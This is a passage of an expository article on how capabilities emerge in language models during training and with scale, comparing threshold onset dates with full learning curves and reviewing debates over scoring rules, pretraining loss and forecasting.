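# Emergence of capabilities in neural networks: training thresholds and full learning curves

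## What a threshold and a learning curve each record

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them on examples until the function gives useful outputs. The network's skills are not programmed by hand but appear during training, some early, some late and some never. Researchers call this the emergence of capabilities, where a capability is what a model can do on a stated task, under a stated prompt and scoring rule. Most of the research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and describes the growth of a skill in one of two ways. One records only the point in training when the model's score on a task passes a threshold that the researcher chose in advance. The other records the whole curve of scores from the start of training to the end. The curve shows when the model passed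 the threshold, but the curve can't be reconstructed from that point alone, and much of the argument over how models develop is about the information that is lost.

### Training runs, scores and checkpoints

A language model begins as a function of randomly chosen numbers, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Each round of adjustment is called a step and uses millions of tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.90 trillion tokens in a body of text with 3.48 trillion words, so a token is on average about nine-tenths of a word.

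The starting parameters and the order of the training text are chosen at random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the seed. Each run produces a different network, and a skill may appear at a different time in each.

A network's score on a test is the share of questions it answers correctly, and it has to be compared with chance, the score that guessing would give. Chance is 25% on a test with four options per question and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer. *Pythia*'s largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026). No analysis of a score like that can show when the model learned something. Small models often have this problem, so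 Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, developed substitute measures for them, because accuracy on some tasks could not distinguish one small model from another.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save partway through training. Its name usually gives its place in the run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists one as "stage1-step19000-tokens80B", which means 19,000 steps and 80 billion tokens into the first stage. A learning curve plots the scores of a series of checkpoints on the same questions against the number of training tokens. Tokens make a better axis than steps for comparing models from different developers, because the number of tokens per step can differ. A step in the run above covers about 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as a step in Pythia.

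Most developers publish only a finished model or nothing at all, so the evidence on learning curves comes from a few public series. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released the series that researchers have used most. It has models of eight sizes, each trained in two versions, one on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within a version, every model read the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes cannot come from the data. The developers saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. The OLMo models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are newer and larger, and their training ran more than ten times as long.

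| Series | Sizes, in parameters | Pretraining tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias (2025) | five, from 14 to 410 million, ten seeds each | 300 billion | 154 per run |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 7, 13 and 32 billion, plus a 1-billion model | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion for the three main sizes | thousands in all |
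| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | all intermediate ones |
| Olmicro (2026) | five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | 1,707 in all |

OLMo 2's training had two stages. Pretraining, on general text, used at least 90% of the computation. A shorter stage followed on selected material with extra mathematics. A late rise in arithmetic scores may therefore reflect the change of text. Walsh and colleagues ran this second stage several times and averaged the resulting networks, so the final published model is not a point on any one run's learning curve. Researchers still commonly use these model series. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), one of the latest studies, uses Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and a set of small GPT-2 models.

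### Two claims under one name

In the study of complex systems, "emergence" has long referred to any behaviour of a whole that is hard to predict from its parts. CSET points out that by this standard everything a neural network can do is emergent. People now also use the term for two narrower claims, which they often confuse with each other.

One sense of emergence concerns scale, meaning the size of a training run in parameters, data or computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. For instance, GPT-3's scores on a test of short sums and products stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then jump at the version with 13 billion parameters.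 Researchers dispute whether such jumps owe more to the models or to the scoring rule. Each point on these graphs is a separate, finished model, so the graphs don't show how any single model acquired the skill.

The other claim is that a single model goes from failing to succeeding at some point in its own training. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence as the first training step at which performance on a task exceeds a threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies this idea to a single question, defining the "point of emergence" as the earliest step at which the model's most probable next token is the correct one. The score on one question can only be 0 or 1, so its curve has to jump even if the probability of the correct token changed gradually.

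A jump in performance between model sizes does not imply a jump during any one model's training. Suppose a large model improves steadily on a task throughout training and finishes at 80%, while every smaller model stays at chance. A graph of the finished models shows a jump, even though the large model improved gradually. Now suppose instead that every model acquires the skill abruptly, and that larger models do so earlier in training. Testing them all after 300 billion tokens again produces a jump, because the models that have not yet acquired the skill still score at chance. The two graphs could look identical, so distinguishing the cases requires testing checkpoints saved during training.

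Comparisons of finished models provide evidence only about jumps between scales. Comparisons by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, can put finished models and checkpoints on one axis, so they provide evidence about both jumps between scales and change within a training run. Theory and experiments with small networks on constructed tasks also address both, because the experimenter can vary the size and watch every step. Repeated runs with different seeds show how much the point at which a model learns a skill varies within training. They also test the jump between scales, because an average over seeds can rise sharply while individual runs split into two groups, successes and failures, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found on a grammar task. Studies that follow saved checkpoints address change within a run, whether they date many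 skills by one threshold, compare the shapes of related curves or measure one skill in several ways.

### The onset date

Write a(t) for the model's score after t tokens of training, and θ for the threshold, the score above which the researcher will count the task as learned. The onset date is then

t(θ) = the first t with a(t) ≥ θ.

In practice, t can only be a point at which someone saved and tested a checkpoint, so the true crossing lies between t and the previous checkpoint. A noisy curve can also reach the threshold once by chance and then drop back. Liu and colleagues guard against this in one version of their analysis by requiring the score to hold for three consecutive checkpoints.

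On some tasks, a model's score never crosses the threshold during training. The onset date is then censored, meaning that it may lie beyond the tested range or may not exist. Liu and colleagues, who followed models for up to a trillion tokens, grouped all such tasks at the end, as though they had emerged at 1,001 billion tokens. This works for ranking tasks but would be misleading in an average. Censoring also affects comparisons between model series. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked performance on a test of whether a model can follow a character's mistaken belief, and found that accuracy depends on both model size and the number of training tokens. Its Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as many tokens as its OLMo 2 models, so a Pythia model without the skill may be too small for it or may have stopped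 training too early.

The threshold θ can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is the same score for every model, such as 50% accuracy. A relative threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score on the task, so a model whose best score is 60% passes a half-of-best threshold at 30%. Liu and colleagues tried both and prefer absolute thresholds, because a weak model can pass a relative one early while still performing poorly. Relative thresholds are also harder to use in practice, because a model's best score isn't known until the run is over, and more training can change the point at which the model is recorded as passing.

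Relative thresholds also go wrong when they ignore chance. If a model's best score on a four-option test is 50%, half of that is 25%, which an untrained network gets by guessing, so the "date of learning" falls at step zero. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) avoids this problem by placing the date where the curve has covered half the distance between chance and the model's best value, which would be 37.5% in this example.

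### The logistic curve and where it crosses a threshold

Real learning curves are often roughly S-shaped, flat at first, then rising, then flat again. The usual formula for such a shape is the four-parameter logistic:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))

Here y is the score and x is the amount of training, commonly the logarithm of the token count, since a billion tokens matter far more at the start of a run than at the end. L is the floor, where the curve begins, normally the chance level. U is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. The midpoint x₀ is the amount of training at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. The rate k sets how steeply the score rises. If x counts factors of ten in tokens and k is 4, training must increase about 12.5-fold for the score to go from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling.

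To find the onset date, set y equal to θ and solve for x. Moving L across and inverting both sides gives

1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)) = (U − L) / (θ − L).

Subtracting 1 leaves (U − θ)/(θ − L) on the right. Taking logarithms and dividing by −k then gives the crossing point:

x = x₀ − (1/k) ln((U − θ) / (θ − L))

This expression contains all four parameters. If one task has a later onset date than another, its whole curve may sit further to the right, or it may have a lower ceiling, or (for a threshold in the upper half of the climb) it may rise more slowly. We cannot tell which from the date alone. But if the threshold is exactly halfway between L and U, the logarithm is zero and the date equals x₀, whatever the rate. When θ is at or above U, there is no solution, because the curve never reaches θ.

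*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) used a close relative of this method. It tested language models of four designs at about 200 points in training and recorded how improbable each of 611 words was to the model in its context. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's record and took the crossing with a cutoff as the word's "age of acquisition". The term comes from research on children, where a word counts as acquired at the age when half of children produce it. (Fitting such curves to sparse and noisy data has difficulties of its own.)

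### Two worked examples

Three hypothetical models are each trained for 200 billion tokens and tested on the same task. The first scores zero until 100 billion tokens and 100% from then on. The second improves linearly from zero at the start of training to 100% at the end. The third reaches 50% at 100 billion tokens, peaks at 60%, and falls to 30% by the end of training.

| Learning curve | Onset date at 50% | Onset date at 80% | Final score |
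|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| Straight line | 100 billion | 160 billion | 100% |
| Peak and fall | 100 billion | never | 30% |

The three models are indistinguishable at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%, so one remedy is to report dates at several thresholds. If a curve only rises, the dates for every possible θ give the full learning curve with its axes exchanged. But an onset date records only the first crossing, so for a curve that also falls, the full set of dates gives only the highest score so far at each moment. The third model's loss of half its peak score would not appear at any threshold. The logistic formula can't represent this loss either, because with a positive rate it never falls.

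Such falls happen in real training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on their benchmark tasks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens) in every model size except the largest, and that the smallest models had the largest drops.

The second example uses the logistic curve. Two tasks share a floor of 0, a rate of 4 per factor of ten in tokens and a midpoint at 100 billion tokens, but the first has a ceiling of 1 and the second a ceiling of 0.6. With θ = 0.5, the first task crosses at its midpoint, 100 billion. For the second, the logarithm is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. Dividing by 4 puts the crossing 0.40 factors of ten after the midpoint, at about 253 billion tokens. The second task therefore needs about two and a half times as many tokens to reach the absolute threshold, although both tasks reach a relative threshold of half the ceiling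 (0.5 and 0.3) at exactly 100 billion.

Both answers are valid. The absolute threshold records when each task becomes feasible to a fixed standard, and the relative one records when each curve is halfway through its own climb. But someone who saw only the absolute dates, 100 and 253 billion, would probably conclude wrongly that the second skill started late. An absolute date also depends on how close θ is to the curve's ceiling. Raising θ slightly, to 0.59, moves the first task's date only to 123 billion but moves the second's to more than a trillion, far past the end of a Pythia run, so the second skill would be censored instead of dated.

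### What each description is good for

The case for using a threshold is strongest when there are many skills to compare. Liu and colleagues followed 91 tasks and chose simple thresholds because they cared about the order in which tasks become feasible and because many of the curves were too irregular to summarise by their shape. A threshold gives each task one number, so tasks can be ranked and the rankings compared across models. Under absolute thresholds, these rankings agreed closely, which would be hard to explain if the crossing points were arbitrary. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the rankings to check during a training run whether a model is ahead of schedule or behind it.

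Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether to release a model or whether to apply a safeguard. CSET similarly argues, about the scoring of single answers, that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. When the task itself sets the pass mark, such as the highest error rate a user can tolerate, θ has a meaning that cannot be derived from the shape of the curve.

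Questions about how a skill develops require the full curve. Whether learning was sudden or gradual depends on the rate of improvement, whether more training would help depends on how close the score is to its ceiling, and whether the model kept the skill depends on what happened after the crossing. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* therefore treats the crossing date as one of several measurements. For each curve within a run, it also records the final level, the amount of fluctuation late in training and the degree of forgetting.

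Forgetting matters even when the only question is whether a model has a capability. The peak-and-fall model in the first example has an onset date of 100 billion tokens, but by the end of training it gets seven questions in ten wrong. Anyone deciding whether to release it should apply the pass mark to the checkpoint that users will get.

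## Models of different sizes compared after training

The idea that capabilities appear at a threshold began with comparisons of fully trained models. Wei and colleagues collected published results from several families of language models, each with much the same design in different sizes. The main ones were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. By definition, smaller models lack an emergent ability, so Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. Emergence in this sense is both sharp and unpredictable, and researchers have since disputed each property.

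### The original examples

Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt and then answered a new question, a method called few-shot prompting. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed. They relied on judgement because any cutoff for "near-random" would also have been subjective. The threshold in this work was therefore a pattern that people recognised on a graph rather than a fixed value of θ.

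In three-digit addition, one of the clearest cases, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). On the MMLU exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above it. Training the larger models took 3 to 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²² for the smaller ones.

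A third example shows that the flat part of such a graph may not be a permanent limit. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, which had none of the design changes they suggested, jumped above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

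Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability requires a particular model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while two larger models, LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), scored near chance. Better training text is one possible reason. A parameter threshold found in one family of models therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

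Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the scoring rule can create the jump while the models improve smoothly. Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct one. Suppose this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, as it roughly does in practice:

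loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

Then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Nothing has jumped so far. But many tests require an answer of several tokens and give credit only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer of n tokens is pⁿ. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation matches the shape of the published graphs.)

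For a five-token answer the numbers are as follows.

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As per-token accuracy p rises, the average number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, but the exact-match score rises with a slope of 5p⁴. One more percentage point of p adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score when p is 0.5, and more than 3 when p is 0.9. A model can therefore make most of its per-token progress before the exact-match score moves much, which makes the late part of the climb look sudden.

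An exact-match score of 50% corresponds to a per-token accuracy p of 0.5 for a one-token answer, 0.87 for a five-token answer (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5), and 0.93 for a ten-token answer. If p grows identically with scale on two tasks, the task with longer answers will therefore cross the 50% threshold at a larger scale.

On multiple-choice tests, a question scores 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.32, raising the correct option's probability from 0.31 to 0.33 changes the score from 0 to 1. When many questions are this close, accuracy on the whole test can rise steeply. The Brier score avoids this jump. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so it changes whenever that probability does.

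Small tests add to the effect. With p at 0.3, exact match on five tokens is about 0.24%, so a model will score zero on a 100-question test nearly four times out of five, even though its true score is above zero. If the graph also has few large models, it will show a row of zeros followed by one or two high points.

### Tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tried this on GPT-3, using the four sizes that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model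 scored above chance on exact match. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as pⁿ predicts.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues could use only published results. They searched BIG-Bench with a formula that divides the range between a family's best and worst scores by the typical step between neighbouring sizes, so that a single large jump among small steps gives a high value. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. A test on LaMDA is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks with a jump in multiple-choice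 accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved steadily with size, but when the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, this ability seemed to appear suddenly. A second set of networks classified handwritten characters. Their accuracy rose smoothly for single characters but sharply when they had to get three in a row right.

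These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but some of the published jumps may have other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Which score measures the ability?

Wei and colleagues had already found part of this when they compared accuracy with cross-entropy, the loss on the correct answer, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved with size even among models whose accuracy was no better than chance. They still called the abilities emergent because they could not predict from the improving loss the size at which accuracy would start to rise. So the two sides agree on many of the facts, and a good part of the dispute is about which score should be used to measure the ability.

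In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends exact match because users want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help the user. Berti and colleagues similarly criticize token edit distance. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model writes 2,724, the answer is off by 7,000 but gets a nearly perfect score because only one digit differs. Token edit distance measures how similar two strings are, which is a doubtful proxy for skill at arithmetic.

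In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak compares the sudden appearance of a capability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many sudden gains in capability disappear when performance is scored differently, but does not conclude that they are all illusions. Long reasoning requires many steps in a row to be correct, and if each of n steps is independently correct with probability p, the probability that all are correct is pⁿ. For a real task, we often don't know how to break the work into simpler, predictable steps until we have solved it, so a smoothly improving quantity may exist without anyone being able to measure it in advance.

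Exact match is therefore useful for deciding whether a model can do a job, but it is a poor guide to how the skill grew. In the five-token example, a model at p = 0.8 gets about two in three answers wrong, even though it already gets each token right 80% of the time.

### Jumps under continuous scores

Several jumps remain under a continuous score, so the choice of score doesn't explain all of them. In Wei's example of transliterating words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink at the model size where the task score begins to rise sharply. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability of the correct answer and still found jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary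 web text. The ability to learn the biographical facts appeared abruptly above a certain model size, and the change was visible in the loss.

Some other evidence on this side is weaker than it looks. Wei and colleagues showed that three tasks kept their jumps under scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's wording with reference answers. But a score can give partial credit without being proportional to the number of errors. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%, so a jump under either could still be caused by the scoring method.

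The critics' statistics also have weaknesses. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if their BIG-Bench formula gave it a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. Berti and colleagues suggest also counting values from 20 to 100, but this would still exclude their own example. They also note that the graphs with extra test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

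Berti and colleagues report that a larger comparison, by Sun and Wang (2025), found no sharp transitions. It covered twelve benchmarks and two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. Scores changed gradually with size, sometimes in waves, and fell among the largest models on some of the harder tests. This is good evidence against a universal size at which models acquire such skills, but weaker evidence about any single family, because pooling thousands of models from families whose scores jump at different sizes would also give a gradual curve.

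Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. Wu and Lo (2024), covered in the same survey, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat, then jumped when both turned upwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore recommends checking whether a jump persists with different question subsets, prompts and metrics. A third explanation, which neither side of the original debate considered, is that runs of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

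Some philosophers and complexity scientists think score curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system reorganises so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that disputes over metrics miss what emergence is. On this view, neither a sharp curve nor a smooth one would settle whether an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to look for a mechanism inside the network, which they have done for only a handful of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

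### The threshold moves with the method of asking

Even with the task and metric fixed, the size at which a skill appears depends on how researchers elicit it. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) therefore defines emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt together. Lu and colleagues (2023) studied 22 tasks and found emergent abilities on only two when the prompt contained no worked examples, according to a summary by Berti and colleagues.

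Snell and colleagues finetuned models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task. They tested both checkpoints and finished models from OpenLLaMA, a public series with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted the results against pretraining loss. On both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, finetuned models began to score above the floor at a weaker stage than models that only saw examples in the prompt. With more finetuning data, even weaker models scored above the floor.

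They turned this regularity into a forecast. Write ℓ for pretraining loss and E for the loss at which performance begins to improve. Their model of a score is

score = A · max(E − ℓ, 0) + B,

a flat line at B that bends upwards once the loss falls below E. For D finetuning examples, they found that E follows k · (log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. They estimated the constants from weak models that they had finetuned on different amounts of data, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of where the skill will appear without finetuning.

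They tested the method on four benchmarks, fitting it only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, whose scores without finetuning were close to the floor. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) of the true value each time. How far ahead the method could predict varied by task. On MMLU, the first models to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much computation as the strongest model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

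The outcome was already known for these benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues also made a prediction about models that did not exist. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.16% at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

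Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would also have brought, or it may bring out a skill that the model already has but doesn't use when prompted. In the second case, the threshold for prompted models marks where the skill becomes easy to elicit, and some models below it already have the skill. A low score under one prompt is then weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. This matters most when the capability is dangerous and a user could finetune the model.

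### Later attempts at prediction

If researchers could predict accuracy from a smooth score, the practical problem would be largely solved, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified one obstacle in multiple-choice tests. Accuracy depends not only on the probability of the correct option but also on the probabilities of the wrong options listed with it, which fluctuate as models grow. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability can therefore give the wrong accuracy.

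Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between pretraining loss and score on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 (61%), scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or jumped late. Only the jumps resemble emergence as Wei and colleagues described it, so the 61% measures how often prediction fails rather than how often scores jump. The pattern for a given task could also change between experiments. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

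The most precise recent forecasts concern much smaller networks. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different seeds, and forecast when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the preceding token. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. In an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm on its own in all ten runs that could not acquire the skill. Howe removed the false alarms by adding a second condition based on how the skill works. The method requires measurements taken during training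 and a known precursor, which most abilities on Wei's list lack.

### What finished models leave out

Neighbouring points on the graphs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* are often far apart in model size. Gopher's sizes jump from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, a factor of nearly 40, and its MMLU score rises above chance somewhere in that gap. Wei replies that models of every intermediate size do not exist in practice, and that a curve which is flat up to some size and then rises would be notable even if the rise were smooth. Wei fairly defends the claim that the rise is unpredictable, but gives up the claim that it is abrupt, which two points cannot support.

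Neighbouring points on the graph can also differ in the amount of training text. Chinchilla's 7.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 199 billion tokens, and its 70-billion-parameter model on 1.34 trillion. The MMLU score jumps between the two, but the larger model had ten times the parameters and almost seven times the text, and the graph cannot separate their effects. The GPT-3 models avoid this problem because all eight were trained on 300 billion tokens.

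How well the training settings suit each model may be another hidden difference. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to choices such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. They measured loss, not task scores, and their models were far smaller than GPT-3. If the same holds for tasks, comparing models that were all tuned equally casually would understate what the smaller ones can do and exaggerate the gap between them and the larger ones.

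Even with more model sizes, equal amounts of text and careful tuning, each score would still come from the end of a different training run. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model finished at 8% on three-digit addition, but that score doesn't show whether it was still improving quickly when training stopped at 300 billion tokens or had levelled off long before.

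## Models compared by pretraining loss

Model size is a poor basis for comparison when the larger models were also trained on more text, as in the Chinchilla family. Training time is also a poor basis, because a large model learns more than a small one from the same 100 billion tokens. Some researchers therefore plot scores against pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting text), which lets them compare partly trained large models with fully trained small ones. If all the scores fall on one curve, size and training time affect them only by changing the loss, and a capability appears below a certain loss regardless of which model reaches it.

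### One axis for size and training time

If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over M tokens is

L = −(1/M) Σ ln pᵢ.

At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 11% on average (a geometric average, because the loss averages logarithms). Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is exp(L), so log-perplexity is the same as the loss. Here the perplexity is about 9, the same as for a model that guessed evenly among nine tokens.

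With the amount of text fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that a skill stays at chance until the loss falls to some value η. Call η the loss threshold. It is a position on the horizontal axis, unlike the threshold θ, which is a score. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the skill appears:

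N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

In a hypothetical example, L∞ is 1.8, and models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters finish training at losses of 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. If the threshold η is 2.2, the two smaller models score at chance and the largest scores above it, so a graph of score against model size shows the skill appearing somewhere past 10 billion parameters. But training the 10-billion model on more text would also bring its loss below 2.2, and the skill would appear with no change in size. Something like this happened with LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

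### The bend near a loss of 2.2

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same design and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each of these had its own run because a model does best when its learning rate reaches its minimum just as the training text runs out, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run has not reached that minimum.

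The loss was computed on the training text, which is close to a held-out measure because the models saw 93.4% of the documents only once. The tests covered six kinds of task in both English and Chinese: factual questions, commonsense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and school mathematics.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start of training as the loss fell. The rank correlation between score and loss ranged from −0.947 to −0.996, and models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores at equal loss. On the other four tests (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores in all three long runs stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but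 present in models with lower loss.

So the score bends at the loss threshold but doesn't jump there. Nor does a bend against loss have the same shape as a bend against tokens. For a score a after t tokens,

da/dt = (da/dL) × (dL/dt).

Loss falls quickly at the start of a run and slowly later, so a score that climbs steadily per unit of loss reduction climbs more and more slowly per token. As long as the loss keeps falling, the checkpoints appear in the same order whether they are plotted by loss or by tokens, but measuring how long the model took to learn something requires the token count.

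Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder. The answer format alone can't explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test, is also multiple-choice with worked examples in the prompt, and its scores rose from the beginning. The shared value of 2.2 is less remarkable given that the four tests form two closely related pairs. The evidence for the bend comes from only three runs, and all 28 smaller models stayed near chance on these tests. Published results for LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters also mostly fell on one curve, but they covered question answering and commonsense, where no bend was expected.

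### The same bend under continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that jumps between model sizes came only from the scoring rule. If the same were true of the bend, it should disappear under a continuous score. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option, and the bend stayed where it was. They also used the Brier score, which for four-option questions is the sum of the squared errors on all four probabilities, averaged over questions. Lower is better.

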